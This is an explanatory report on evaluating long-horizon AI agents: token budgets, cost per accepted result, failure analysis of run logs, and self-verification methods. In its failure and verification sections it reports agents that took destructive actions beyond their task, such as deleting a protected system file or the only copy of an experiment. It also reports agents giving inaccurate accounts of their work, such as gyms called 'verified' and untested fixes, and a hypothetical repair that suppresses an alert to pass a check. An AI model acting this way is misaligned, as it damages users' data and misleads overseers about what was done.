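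McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, found clearer progress on benchmarks that included software, mathematics and cybersecurity. Among the tasks each model solved in at least two runs, newer models succeeded more consistently on every benchmark except a medical one.

The two results conflict less than they seem to, because they use different measures. An agent that goes from never solving a task to solving it three times in five becomes more useful to anyone who can retry, but its Princeton consistency score on that task drops from 1 to 0.04. McFadyen and colleagues would count the same change as an improvement in the range of tasks the model can solve. The drop in consistency matters more to someone who wants to leave an agent unsupervised.

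### Success and the token budget

AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, says that raising an agent's token budget rarely helped until recently, because models lost track of long investigations or couldn't recover from mistakes. But since November 2025, it has found that new models can make good use of 10 to 50 times as many tokens on cybersecurity tasks.

AISI's *More compute, more capability*, published in July 2026, reports longer time horizons with larger token budgets. On cybersecurity tasks, the best models had an 80% horizon of about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens per task and about 14 hours with 50 million. The horizon of one recent model rose from around 40 minutes to around 4 hours over the same range. About 8% of the tasks needed at least 10 million tokens.

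This happens largely because longer tasks need more tokens. AISI examined the successful run that used the fewest tokens on each of 211 METR software tasks and 78 of its own cybersecurity tasks. Token use rose with human time to a power of roughly 0.7 to 1, so a task that takes a person ten times as long needs roughly five to ten times as many tokens. A fixed token cap therefore stops agents on the longest tasks first, and an evaluator may conclude that the model lacks the ability when it only ran out of tokens. In one simulated network attack that would take an expert about 20 hours, no model could succeed with fewer than 30 million tokens.

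Comparing models at one fixed budget can also hide how far apart they are, because newer models generally gain more from extra tokens. Suppose two models each solve 45% of tasks with 2.5 million tokens, but with 50 million one still solves 45% and the other solves 75%. An evaluator who tests only at the smaller budget will call them equal. For models released over the past year, AISI's trend in horizons was also about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million.

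AISI explained in May that it set a low cap because models otherwise succeeded so often that it couldn't calculate their horizons. It had only six tasks of eight hours or more, so the 14-hour figure is probably rough, much like METR's estimates before METR added harder tasks.

The July results are also less relevant to software benchmarks than they first appear. AISI reports that going from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance on two of these, TerminalBench and SWE-bench Pro, by about 25%. But evaluators often already allow that much. McFadyen and colleagues found that raising the budget from the top of the usual range added very little on either of them, but much more on FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark with a smaller usual budget:

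| Benchmark | Usual budget | Larger budget | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Pro | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points |
| TerminalBench | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points |
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points |

Much larger software projects may still need much larger budgets. AISI cites MirrorCode, an Epoch AI benchmark in which agents rebuild existing programs from scratch. On this benchmark, one recent model used as many as a billion tokens on work that would take an engineer weeks.

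How evaluators count successes also affects these results. McFadyen and colleagues let agents submit many answers within one run and counted the run as a success if any answer was correct. On SWE-bench Pro, this gave a score 14.4 percentage points higher than counting only the first answer. In half of their runs, they also told the agent whether each answer was right. An engineer with thorough tests can give an agent similar feedback, but many failures have no such tests yet.

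A token budget can be spent on one long run or split across several shorter ones. With 30 million tokens per task on SWE-bench Pro, one long run solved 67.3% of tasks, while at least one of ten shorter runs sharing the same budget succeeded on 70.1%. Achieving that gain of 2.8 percentage points in practice requires a way to identify a correct result among the ten. Splitting the budget helped newer models less, and on TerminalBench Claude Opus 4.6 did better with a single long run.

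Evaluators can avoid most of these problems by reporting success at several budgets. In a review of ways to measure ability, METR (2026) notes that a single budget is good enough when more spending barely changes the score. METR also recommends telling agents their budget in advance, since people plan differently when they have a week rather than a day.

### The cost of an accepted result

Buyers pay for failed attempts as well as successful ones. Erol, El and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-of-Pass*, divide the cost of one attempt by its chance of success. An agent that succeeds with probability p needs 1/p attempts on average, provided its attempts are independent. For work that a person reviews after every run, and if the reviewer catches every failure, this becomes:

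cost per accepted result = (run cost + review cost) / success rate

If each run costs $40, each review costs $60, and 46% of runs succeed, the agent needs an average of about 2.17 attempts to produce an accepted result. At $100 per attempt, that result costs about $217.

At $150 an hour, the rate METR has used for skilled labor, a person would cost $450 for a three-hour task, more than twice as much as the agent. A person would be cheaper for a one-hour task, at $150, and the costs would be equal for a task of about 87 minutes. Halving the cost of review, the larger expense here, would save $65 per accepted result, while halving the run cost would save $43.

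The calculation changes if the agent can never solve some of the tasks. Suppose that out of 100 tasks, it always solves 30, has an even chance on 32, and never solves the other 38. Its average is still 46%, but retrying the failures quickly becomes expensive:

| Attempt | Runs | Cost | New accepted results | Cost of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | $10,000 | 46 | $217 |
| 2 | 54 | $5,400 | 8 | $675 |
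| 3 | 46 | $4,600 | 4 | $1,150 |
| 4 | 42 | $4,200 | 2 | $2,100 |

If these are three-hour tasks, the company should hand each failure to a person after one attempt, because a second attempt costs $100 and has only a 15% chance of saving $450. With one attempt per task, the company spends $10,000 on the agent and $24,300 on people for the remaining 54 tasks. Doing all 100 by hand would cost $45,000, so the agent saves about 24%. Someone who applied the $217 figure to every task would expect to save 52%.

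Erol and colleagues treat the cost of a task that a model can't solve as infinite, then choose either a model or an expert for each problem, whichever is cheaper. In practice, a company often learns which tasks the agent can't solve only by paying for failed runs.

Missed errors can make the agent look cheaper than it is. If the reviewer in this example misses one bad result in ten, about five of the 54 failures get through. The cost per accepted result drops from $217 to $195 because the company accepts more results for the same money. But if each missed error later costs $2,000 to fix, the average cost of the 46 correct results is about $452, slightly more than a person would cost. A fair comparison would also include the cost of people's mistakes.

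### Published costs

Costs on ordinary benchmarks are low. Kapoor and Stroebl (2025), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, report 21,730 runs across nine benchmarks for about $40,000, or $1.84 a run. According to *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026), the leaderboard had 242 evaluations by early 2026, each covering a whole benchmark, at a total cost of about $46,000. That averages $190 per evaluation. Neither total includes human review, and many of the tasks are far shorter than the multi-hour tasks companies would want to delegate.

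Costs can rise steeply near the limit of what an agent can do. *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (Ord, December 2025) used a METR chart to estimate what agents cost per hour of human work. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour (roughly $10 per task) on tasks that take a human 45 minutes, and about $120 an hour (roughly $240 per task) on two-hour tasks, which matches the hourly rate Ord used for a human engineer. Some of the underlying prices were estimates and may be several times too high, and GPT-5 is now an old model. The steep rise is still plausible, because Ord found that every agent on the chart eventually gained less and less from extra spending.

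METR (2026) compared what agents and people achieve for the same money in the NanoGPT speedrun. Interviews with two frequent contributors suggested that each 1% improvement takes a person about 16 hours, which METR valued at roughly $2,500. After spending more than $10,000, METR estimated that agents were better value than people only up to a budget limit, which ranged from zero to $3,000 depending on the model. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 made real improvements, but the apparent gains from GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 disappeared when METR retested them.

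Experiments made up 70–90% of the cost of most of these runs, so an estimate based only on tokens would have missed most of the cost. METR had given the agents constant access to four GPU machines and thinks the agents used them inefficiently. Open-ended research can also use up a large budget without producing anything acceptable, as happened with GPT-5.6 Sol's $3,000 budget.

Published costs are often too unreliable for choosing between similar agents. Srinivasan (2026), in *Beyond Leaderboard Ranks*, analyzed 58,197 results from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard and found that reported costs differed by a factor of up to 11.7 from standardized estimates based on token counts. Srinivasan also ranked the best-value agents on seven benchmarks by price. In 27 of the 35 steps from one agent to the next more expensive one, there wasn't enough data to establish that the more expensive agent was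 more accurate.

A company can choose an agent more cheaply by testing several on a few tasks, dropping the weaker half, and giving the rest more tasks. On SWE-bench, this method met Srinivasan's standard for a good choice at 6.6% of the cost of testing every agent on every task, though it required knowing in advance what each task would cost.

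## Studies of run logs: where long investigations go wrong

Researchers read run logs step by step to learn why a run failed, which success rates and costs don't explain. In 2026, several teams published large collections of labeled failures. Researchers can also use the logs to test a popular argument that long runs are bound to fail because small errors multiply.

### The compounding argument

Suppose a task takes 100 steps, each step depends on the one before, and an agent gets each one right 99% of the time. The chance of getting all 100 right is 0.99^100, or 37%. With 300 steps, it is 5%.

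Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn this calculation around. If p is the chance of success at each step, the number of steps a model can complete with a success rate of s is:

H = ln(s) / ln(p)

An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time has an even chance of completing a 69-step task. At 99.9%, the task can be 693 steps long. This improvement of 0.9 percentage points would hardly show up on a test of short tasks, but it gives the agent the same chance of completing a task ten times as long.

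The argument assumes that errors are independent, so one error doesn't make the next more likely, and that the agent never corrects any of them. The possibility of correction makes a big difference. Suppose the agent still gets 1% of its steps wrong but fixes some of those errors before they do any harm:

| Share of errors the agent corrects | Success over 100 steps | Success over 300 steps |
|---|---|---|
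| None | 37% | 5% |
| Half | 61% | 22% |
| Nine in ten | 90% | 74% |

Agents correct many of their errors. In *Failure as a Process*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) studied 1,794 runs on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks. In 71% of the 610 successful runs, the agent made at least one error and recovered from it.

How often agents recover from a mistake depends heavily on the kind of work. Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, studied 1,851 terminal runs, 565 code-repair runs and 102 bioinformatics runs. After a first mistake, agents completed the task in 72% of the code-repair runs but only 19% of the terminal runs. Rahman and colleagues attribute the gap to feedback, because a failing test can reveal a mistake the agent overlooked. They call the recovery figures directional because they come from smaller samples.

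Errors also cluster. In the code-repair runs, a step was wrong 3.0% of the time after a correct step and 40.4% of the time after a wrong one. In the terminal runs, the figures were 5.3% and 58.1%. This clustering increases the share of runs with no errors. At the code-repair rates, about 42% of runs of average length (28 steps) would have none, compared with 25% if the same number of errors occurred at random.

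Some of this clustering may occur only because runs with hard tasks or weak models have more errors throughout. Sinha and colleagues avoided this problem by controlling how many errors appeared in a model's history. They gave models a list of words with a number for each, then named one word at a time and asked for the running total. When they edited the history to contain more wrong totals, the model made more new mistakes. Larger models had the same weakness, but models that reason before answering largely avoided it, so the effect is probably weaker in current agents.

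*The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) also tests the argument, by making tasks longer on purpose. It introduces HORIZON, a benchmark of more than 700 tasks involving websites, operating systems, databases and simulated robots. The researchers lengthened tasks by inserting steps that an agent couldn't skip or by combining several tasks into one, and collected more than 3,100 runs by GPT-5 and Claude 4 models.

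As tasks got longer, success held steady or declined slowly at first and then collapsed. If errors simply compounded, it would have fallen fastest at the start. The collapse came at very different task lengths. An agent that reliably moved one block with a simulated robot could fail completely when a task needed three steps in a row, while agents working with databases kept a moderate success rate on longer tasks.

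METR's repeated runs also fit poorly with simple compounding. If GPT-5 failed because of unlucky slips at random steps, its results would have been mixed on most tasks near its time horizon, but they were mixed on only about a third. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long-running agents, concludes that independent compounding is a useful baseline but not a confirmed law. It describes outcomes as bimodal, with runs usually going either fine or badly wrong, and says researchers can't yet reliably predict which will happen.

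### Errors that start early and stay hidden

Zhao and colleagues studied 1,184 failed runs with a median length of 27 steps. The error that determined the outcome came at a median of step 7. By about step 12, the run had reached a point from which the agent did not recover, although a better agent might have. The first visible sign of trouble appeared around step 16.

In one of these runs, an agent tried to enter the folder of a code repository at step 2. The command failed without an error message. The agent assumed it had worked and built an entire website in the wrong folder. Nothing looked wrong until step 23, when the agent tried to save its work to the repository and the system reported there was no repository there.

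*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* reports a similar pattern in 95 failed runs by teams of agents. Where the starting point of the error could be measured, it was a median of 18% of the way through the run. In 68 of the 95 runs, the log contained evidence against the error before the run failed, but agents acted on that evidence in only seven of those. In 19 runs, an agent acknowledged the evidence and carried on anyway. One agent assigned to verify a list of gyms noted that the distances were "simulated" and still reported the gyms as verified.

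That study didn't examine successful runs, where ignored evidence might be just as common. Zhao and colleagues compared both kinds of run and found visible error signals in 74% of successful runs and 72% of failed ones, but agents responded to at least one in 92% of the successful runs and only 37% of the failed ones. Part of this gap arises because, in failed runs, they counted only responses made before the run became unrecoverable, which often left just a few steps.

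Rahman and colleagues found no single turning point in about 43% of failed runs. Several weak decisions gradually added up in these runs, so a method that always names one step as the decisive error will give a misleading answer.

### What goes wrong

The logs contain many kinds of failure, but how common each kind is now is uncertain. The runs in *Failure as a Process* date from May 2025 onward and used models such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. The agents solved only 19% to 45% of the tasks, depending on the model and scaffold. HORIZON used models of the same generation. Stronger models may have a different mix of failures, but engineers can still learn from the kinds found in these studies.

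Zhao and colleagues attribute 57.9% of decisive errors to agents ignoring, forgetting or misreading information they could have used, and 32.8% to missing knowledge or skill. An early false assumption was the most common single cause, at 30.7%. For example, an agent that had to create a shared folder in a protected location tried to use `sudo`, a program for running commands as an administrator, and got an error that the program was not found. The agent took this to mean that it lacked permission and built the folder somewhere else, without ever checking which permissions it had.

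Agents can also lose track of information they already have. Wang and colleagues distinguish information that has dropped out of the context window from information that is still there but overlooked. In one web task, an agent scrolling through a list of programmers lost the figures it had read earlier because they no longer fitted in the window. Another agent ran a script that deleted a sensitive system file, even though its instructions not to modify such files were still in its context. A larger context window would have helped only the agent with the list. Compaction, in which a model summarizes the run, adds another risk because a model that selects by relevance to the task may leave out a safety rule that hasn't come up yet.

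Persisting with a poor plan can waste many hours. One company compared two runs at the same machine learning task. In one, the agent spent roughly 14 hours on an elaborate multi-stage training method, while in the other it reached the same performance in under three hours by trying 19 simpler alternatives. Two runs are too few to show how often this happens, but it appears to be common, judging by the logs that Zhao and colleagues labeled. In 24% of failed runs, the agent spent most of its remaining steps repairing the wrong problem, and these runs accounted for 39% of all steps taken after a run could no longer succeed. In another 15% of failed runs, the agent kept repeating the same approach.

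Successful recoveries took a median of five steps, compared with 12 for failed attempts. Zhao and colleagues therefore recommend limiting how long an agent may try to repair an error. This would save money but also stop some slow attempts that would have succeeded.

Other agents stop too soon. In 18% of the failed runs, the agent gave up almost immediately after the point that Zhao and colleagues mark as unrecoverable, with a median of two steps left. They define that point by the absence of any later recovery, so some of these agents might have recovered if they had continued. In a clear case at the company with the 14-hour run, an agent read ten accurate notes from earlier runs about memory limits, data-loading errors and long training times, concluded that the environment was hostile, and did nothing for 12 hours. The solution, turning off one data-loading feature, took about ten minutes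 to rediscover.

A run can also cause damage even if it passes its test. Rahman and colleagues describe an agent that ran out of disk space while building a project and deleted the largest folder it could find, which held the only copy of a long-running experiment. The benchmark still scored the run as a success. Their safety audit flagged 65 unsafe actions across the runs. None was necessary for the task, and three-quarters were irreversible. The two language models that judged these actions often disagreed, so the true number is uncertain.

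Agents can also cause odd kinds of damage. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* describes a run in a simulated company where an agent had to ask a colleague named Alex Turner where some code was. The agent renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to someone else, and spent the remaining 81 turns waiting for a reply, without ever changing the name back.

### Finding the decisive error

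Researchers have built tests in which a model has to explain why an agent failed, similar to root-cause tests on ordinary software. *LongRCA Bench* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,140 failed runs with a median length of 145 steps. It defines the decisive error as the earliest step that introduces an error that is relevant to the failure and never repaired. A step that only carries out a mistaken earlier instruction doesn't count. The decisive error occurs a median of 48 steps before the end of the run.

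In one run, agents planning a trip recorded nightly hotel prices as totals for a two-night stay. Later steps used the wrong figures, and a check corrected the food budget but not the lodging cost. The benchmark places the error at step 73, where the agent started recording the prices. But the agent didn't record the price of the hotel it eventually chose until step 74. A method that named step 74 would get no credit under exact-match scoring, although it would help an engineer just as much.

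The best of five existing methods identified the exact step where the error began in 13.2% of the runs. Zhang and colleagues developed another method that uses summaries to pick out suspicious steps, then compares those steps with earlier instructions to locate the error. It found the exact step in 24.1% of runs and came within five steps in 37.4%. On a sample of 200 runs, replacing DeepSeek-V4-Flash with GPT-5.6 Sol, a stronger model, raised the score only from 27% to 30%.

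People find this hard too. When two annotators labeled the same run, they chose the same step only 40.3% of the time, and 38.1% of the pairs of labels were more than 20 steps apart. Two experts settled the disagreements, but a method that matches the final label 24.1% of the time looks better given how often the annotators disagreed.

Rahman and colleagues found similar weaknesses when they asked six leading models to find the first mistake. No model found it in more than a third of the failed code-repair or terminal runs. GPT-5.5 named the exact step in 21.9% of the code-repair runs but came within three steps in 48.7%, which would often be close enough for an engineer.

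Microsoft's AgentRx gives the model more evidence. It generates checks from the tools' specifications, any company policies and the log itself, and runs each check wherever it applies. If an agent tells a customer that 11 kinds of T-shirt are available, one check recounts them in the shop's data. A language model then reads the list of violations and picks the first error the agent didn't recover from. Microsoft's *Systematic debugging for AI agents* reports that on 115 annotated failures, this method located the error 23.6 percentage points more often than prompting a model alone. The current version, *AgentRx* (Barke, Goyal and colleagues, 2026), has 170 failures. People took 20 to 24 minutes on average to label each one, so labeling thousands of failed runs by hand would be impractical.

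All these results depend on the labels, which researchers made in different ways. Most of the agreement figures below are Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. The lengths are medians or averages.

| Study | Length of runs in steps | Who labeled them | Agreement between people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | varied on purpose | a language model | 0.61 on 40 runs |
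| Zhao and colleagues | 27 (failed runs) | a model drafted the labels and two people decided | 0.78 to 0.94 |
| Rahman and colleagues | 10 to 33 | people marked the first mistake and models sorted mistakes by type | 0.73 on the step |
| *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* | 9 to 33 | a language model | not measured |
| Barke and colleagues | 3 to 36 | people | 0.89 on 30 runs |
| Zhang and colleagues | 145 | 22 students, with two experts for disagreements | same step in 40.3% of pairs |

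Most of these runs are much shorter than a multi-hour investigation with hundreds of tool calls. People seem to disagree most about the longest runs, so labels for multi-hour runs may be even less certain. Models also disagree about labels. When Rahman and colleagues had two models sort mistakes, their agreement was only 0.30 for 88 detailed types but 0.66 for ten broad families, so the broad results are more trustworthy.

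Sometimes a run fails because of something outside the agents, such as a content filter. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* examined Who&When, an older collection of failures that several of these studies use. In 26 of the 58 runs by one system, the model provider's content filter stopped the agent in charge. In 25 of those, the scaffold then produced a final answer that no agent had written. The original labels attributed 21 of these failures to one of the other agents. A method trained on these labels would learn to attribute such failures to the wrong part of the system.

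### Recovering a failed run

Once an agent knows where a run went wrong, it still has to repair the consequences. *From Trace to Fix* (Huang and Lim, 2026) describes an agent that had to recover six missing database records. The records existed only in a log file, and one of the agent's first commands caused the database program to delete that file without showing an error. The agent repeatedly rebuilt the log and deleted it again. It didn't work out what was happening until it had made about 95 tool calls, and it ran out of time two calls later. Blaming the final error wouldn't show what information the agent had lost, and starting again would discard whatever work was still valid.

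Huang and Lim separated the value of a better diagnosis from that of a better repair method. Their diagnosis lists the requirements that the task still doesn't meet and ranks the earlier steps that could explain them. Their repair method plans checks and repairs within a fixed budget. They restored 60 tasks to the same failed state and tried every combination:

| | Basic repair | Improved repair |
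|---|---|---|
| Basic diagnosis | 19 of 60 recovered | 27 of 60 |
| Improved diagnosis | 26 of 60 | 40 of 60 |

Better diagnosis therefore led to seven more recovered tasks with basic repair and 13 more with improved repair. In a separate test on 120 cases, every method started with a verified diagnosis. An agent that continued from there recovered 35.0% of the tasks, while the full repair method recovered 67.5%. A simpler method that kept part of its budget for repairs recovered 61.7%, so that reserve may account for much of the gain.

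These conditions are favorable because Huang and Lim chose cases with a reproducible failed state and with checks and repairs ready to use, which a company's live system may not offer. Huang and Lim have also not yet run some of the supporting analyses.

Restoring an earlier saved state, a simpler remedy, would have been enough in only 35 of the 95 failed runs, according to *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*. In 56, the fault was in the plan, the task description or the rule for when to stop, so the agent would probably have repeated it.

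Choosing a different run can be easier than repairing a failed one. Rahman and colleagues trained a small model called Scout to find mistakes in logs, then used it to choose among several attempts at each task. This raised success on Terminal-Bench from 81.8% for a single attempt to 90.2%, a gain of seven or eight tasks out of 89. On SWE-bench Verified, success rose from 75.6% to 78.0%. Most of the logs Scout was trained on came from terminal tasks, which may explain the larger gain on Terminal-Bench. On bioinformatics tasks, which weren't in its training data, the gain was about three percentage points.

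Catching the error while the agent can still correct it would be even better. Zhao and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.6 read only the first part of each of 600 runs and judge whether the run was already past saving. About 82% of its alarms were correct, but at best it caught only 28.8% of the failures, and it flagged fewer than 9% before the run was past saving. Given only the task's name and not its requirements, it caught 18.2%. A monitor therefore needs to know what the agent is supposed to achieve, since many errors look like sensible steps toward a different goal.

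*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* also considers which other remedies could have addressed the errors in its 95 runs. An independent reviewer that read the evidence the agents ignored could have addressed 74% of them. Setting fixed requirements and limits for the task at the start could have addressed 67%, and checking beliefs against the environment before acting on them 43%. These percentages come from the judgments of the model that labeled the logs. The study didn't rerun the tasks with any of the remedies in place, so it doesn't show how many of the failures they would have prevented.

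## How agents check their own work

An agent that works for hours without human supervision has to decide whether a repair works or an experiment supports its conclusion. Its checks range from a formal proof, which covers every possible input, to a review of its own work, which may add very little. The checks below are ordered from strongest to weakest by how reliably they catch the agent's own mistakes.

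Suppose a payment app splits restaurant bills. It pays the restaurant in full, divides the total by the number of diners, and rounds each share down to a whole cent. Three people who split a $10.00 bill pay $3.33 each, so the app collects $9.99 and loses a cent. A nightly job compares each bill with the money collected and raises an alert if they differ. The company asks an agent to find and fix the cause of the recurring alerts.

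A correct repair charges one of the diners $3.34. A bad repair makes the nightly job ignore differences under five cents, which stops the alerts while the app keeps losing money. If the app handles 10,000 three-way bills a day and remainders of 0, 1 and 2 cents are equally common, it loses about $100 a day.

### A formal proof checker

An agent can write the bill-splitting function in a formal language such as Lean, along with a specification of what the function must do and a proof that it meets the specification. A program called a checker tests every step of the proof against fixed rules and rejects any proof with a gap, however confident the agent is. A complete proof covers every possible bill, not just the ones someone tested. The computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem relies on the same kind of checker.

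The proof is only as useful as the specification. Suppose the agent specifies only that the shares must add up to the total. A function that charges the first diner $10.00 and the others nothing meets that requirement, and the checker will accept it. The agent also has to require that no two shares differ by more than a cent. Together, the two requirements leave only one answer, apart from who pays the extra cents. If the total is T cents and n diners each pay q cents, except for k of them who pay q + 1, then:

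T = nq + k, with k less than n

q is T divided by n, rounded down, and k is the remainder. For $10.00 and three diners, q is 333 and k is 1.

The bad repair can't meet this specification, because the shares still add up to $9.99. But an agent that misunderstood the problem might instead write a specification that requires the nightly job not to report differences under five cents, and then prove the bad repair correct. Models do have trouble writing specifications. Claude Opus 4.8, for example, wrote incomplete ones for Ma and colleagues. Someone also has to check the proof for unproved assumptions and check that the formal version of the code matches the one the company runs.

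### Reproducing the failure

Most software has no formal specification, so the next best check is for the agent to reproduce the failure, apply the repair, and repeat the same steps. If the failure disappears, and comes back when the agent removes the repair, the repair almost certainly stopped the failure. This evidence comes from running the software, so it doesn't depend on the agent's reasoning.

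*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that did not check its fix. A developer had reported that a program couldn't find its database tables. The agent added code to create them and reported that they would now exist when the program needed them. The developer restarted the server and got the same errors. The agent's code discarded any group of database commands that began with a comment, and every group did. The agent could have discovered the failure by restarting the server itself.

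This check can still pass a bad repair if the agent reproduces the wrong symptom. If the agent replays yesterday's bills and counts alerts, it finds many before the bad repair and none after, so the repair passes. The agent would catch the bad repair if it counted missing cents instead.

An agent needs many attempts to check whether it has fixed an intermittent failure. If the failure appears in 5% of attempts and the repair does nothing, the agent still has a 36% chance of seeing 20 clean attempts in a row (0.95^20). It needs 59 clean attempts in a row to bring that chance below 5%. At 2.4 hours per attempt, the length of a replay in the checkout example, 59 attempts would take almost six days.

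### Existing tests

Running the project's existing tests shows whether the change has broken anything that earlier developers thought to test. These tests were written before the agent formed its theory of the fault, so they are unlikely to reflect any misunderstanding in that theory. But they may have nothing to do with the fault. The payment app's tests might split a $9.00 bill three ways and check that the nightly job flags a missing $5. Both tests would pass on the original code, after the good repair and after the bad one.

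*Test Coverage Analysis of Agentic Pull Requests* (2026) examines how much agent-submitted code existing tests execute, using 532 submissions in Java and 4,350 in Python. It cites earlier research in which nearly a third of accepted agent submissions later needed bug fixes or restructuring. Passing relevant tests doesn't guarantee that a repair is acceptable, either. In METR's review, maintainers would have rejected about half of the repairs that passed.

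Agents often treat passing tests as a sign that the work is finished. In *Multi-step SWE*, Zeng, Liu and Lin (2026) gave nine models 69 tasks, each a chain of 5 to 15 engineering requests on the same code, with two to four hours for each request. Many requests came with public tests, but the score usually depended on hidden ones. Agents that failed had often stopped once the public tests or their own tests passed. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, completed a whole chain in only 18.5% of its runs, though this is a strict standard because one failed request fails the whole task.

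### Tests the agent writes

An agent can fill gaps in the existing tests by writing its own, ideally before the repair so that it can confirm they fail on the faulty code. But the agent also decides what the correct result is, so its tests can be wrong. If it believes that losing a cent is normal rounding when $10 is split three ways, it may write a test that expects three shares of $3.33, and the faulty code will pass.

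Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents*, studied 5,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified. More than half of the automatic checks in the agents' tests required one exact value, which the agent had to know in advance. The test files also contained roughly three to eight times as many print statements as checks. Agents therefore used many of these files to see what the program did, and then judged the output themselves.

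Chen and colleagues also changed the instructions to see whether the tests helped. GPT-5.2 had rarely written new test files, but it did so on most tasks when told to. It wrote about 20% more tokens and solved 359 of the 500 tasks, the same number as before, though 27 of these were tasks it had previously failed. When told not to write test files, Kimi K2 Thinking read about half as many tokens and solved 13 fewer tasks, and DeepSeek v3.2 Reasoner solved nine fewer.

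None of these differences was statistically significant, but that doesn't show the tests are useless. Kimi's result is compatible with anything from a loss of 6.4 percentage points to a gain of 1.2. The repairs were also mostly short, so this experiment can't measure whether a test written in the first hour of a long task could catch damage done in the fifth.

### A second model as reviewer

The agent or its scaffold can send the finished work to another model, which looks for errors and accepts or rejects the work. Approval shows only that the second model found no errors. If the reviewer of the bad repair gets just the changed lines, it sees a five-cent tolerance in an accounting job, which is common enough to look harmless. Including the list of mismatched bills makes the reviewer more likely to check what caused the differences.

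The most discouraging results come from *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026), which asked ten models to review code that the same ten models had written. Each reviewer got 2,180 pieces of code in matched pairs, with each pair containing a wrong and a correct answer by the same model to the same request. Seven lenient reviewers, including four Claude models and Kimi K3, accepted 77–95% of the wrong code. The three strict reviewers, GPT-5.6, GPT-6.1 and GPT-6 Astra, rejected 41–58% of the correct code, and they accepted correct code at a rate at most 15 percentage points higher than wrong code. They were therefore mostly more likely to reject any code and only slightly better at finding errors. These results apply to reviewers with the information this experiment gave them, and a reviewer that can reproduce the failure might do much better.

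Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, tested whether a model's work should be reviewed by a different model. Claude Opus 4.6 produced 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts with 150 planted errors. Two reviews by Opus 4.6 in fresh sessions found 42.7% of the errors, while one such review plus one by GPT-5.4 found 56.7%. Only about 41% of the errors that either model found were found by both. But the mixed pair wasn't significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so the gain may have come from GPT-5.4 being a better reviewer. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a cheaper model, did no better than Opus 4.6 reviewing its own work.

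Planted errors also make self-review look better than it probably is, because the agent didn't make them out of a false belief and so has less reason to overlook them. Some of Song's records are also uncertain. Song discarded one self-review run because 92% of its findings appeared word for word in the script that had created the files.

The scaffold also has to confirm that a review took place. *Cross-Provider Review as a Runtime Contract for Coding Agents* (2026) requires evidence that the reviewer received all the material, returned a usable answer, and came from a separate provider. While testing these rules, the developers found that their software could count a canceled review as completed.

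### The agent's own review

The weakest check is for the agent to reread its work and decide whether it is right. This can catch slips, such as a forgotten file or a misread number, but it does little to correct a mistaken belief, because the agent brings the same belief to the review. For example, an agent that considers a lost cent normal will again accept a five-cent tolerance when it rereads its work.

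A fresh session removes the earlier conversation, but the model still has the same tendencies. Song scored reviews on both the share of planted errors they found and the share of their findings that were real. Opus 4.6 did poorly both when it reviewed its work in the same session (27.1%) and when it did so in a fresh one (28.6%), and the difference wasn't significant.

Self-review can make an agent's work worse. In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (2026), GPT-5.5 improved its drafts by reviewing them, but Claude Opus 4.7 made its own worse. This may be because Opus 4.7 had already done more checking while writing, since it took 86 seconds per task compared with 39 for GPT-5.5. In one case, a reviewer replaced a correct rule with one that failed the hidden tests.

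Judging research and other open-ended work also requires taste. In Epoch AI's November test, Hong found that models preferred their own output to better work by people. An agent with this bias may keep its own draft when someone offers it a better one. Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026) describes research by Jinming Yang and others on 20 models, in which greater ability didn't reduce this bias and sometimes increased it. The Decoder reported in July 2026 that AI judges also failed to replace human graders on the Remote Labor Index, a benchmark of real freelance jobs. In one of those jobs, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to make an attractive picture of a building, while its actual 3D model of the building remained flawed.

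An agent can fail even after a problem has been noticed. In 31% of the 95 failed runs in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, an agent or a tool flagged something wrong, but no response removed the error.

### When the check shares the mistake

A faulty check can still be useful. Suppose an agent gets 46% of its results right, and the check accepts every right result and 20% of the wrong ones. Out of 100 results, it accepts the 46 right ones and 10.8 of the 54 wrong ones, so 81% of the accepted results (46 / 56.8) are right.

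This assumes that the check is equally likely to miss any kind of mistake. Suppose instead that half of the wrong results come from a misunderstanding that the check shares, as when an agent writes a test that expects three shares of $3.33. The check passes all 27 of those and 20% of the other 27, so it accepts 32.4 wrong results:

| Check | Right results accepted | Wrong results accepted | Accepted results that are right |
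|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46 | 54 | 46% |
| Passes 20% of wrong results | 46 | 10.8 | 81% |
| Same, but shares half of the agent's mistakes | 46 | 32.4 | 59% |
| Shares all of the agent's mistakes | 46 | 54 | 46% |
| Two checks that each pass 20%, independently | 46 | 2.2 | 96% |

A second check helps this much only if it misses different mistakes from the first. If it passes exactly the same wrong results, the figure stays at 81%. The reviewers in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* would hardly help. If they performed as well on these 100 results as in that experiment, at most 57% of the results they accepted would be right, and the reviewer with the highest percentage would reject more than half of the right results.

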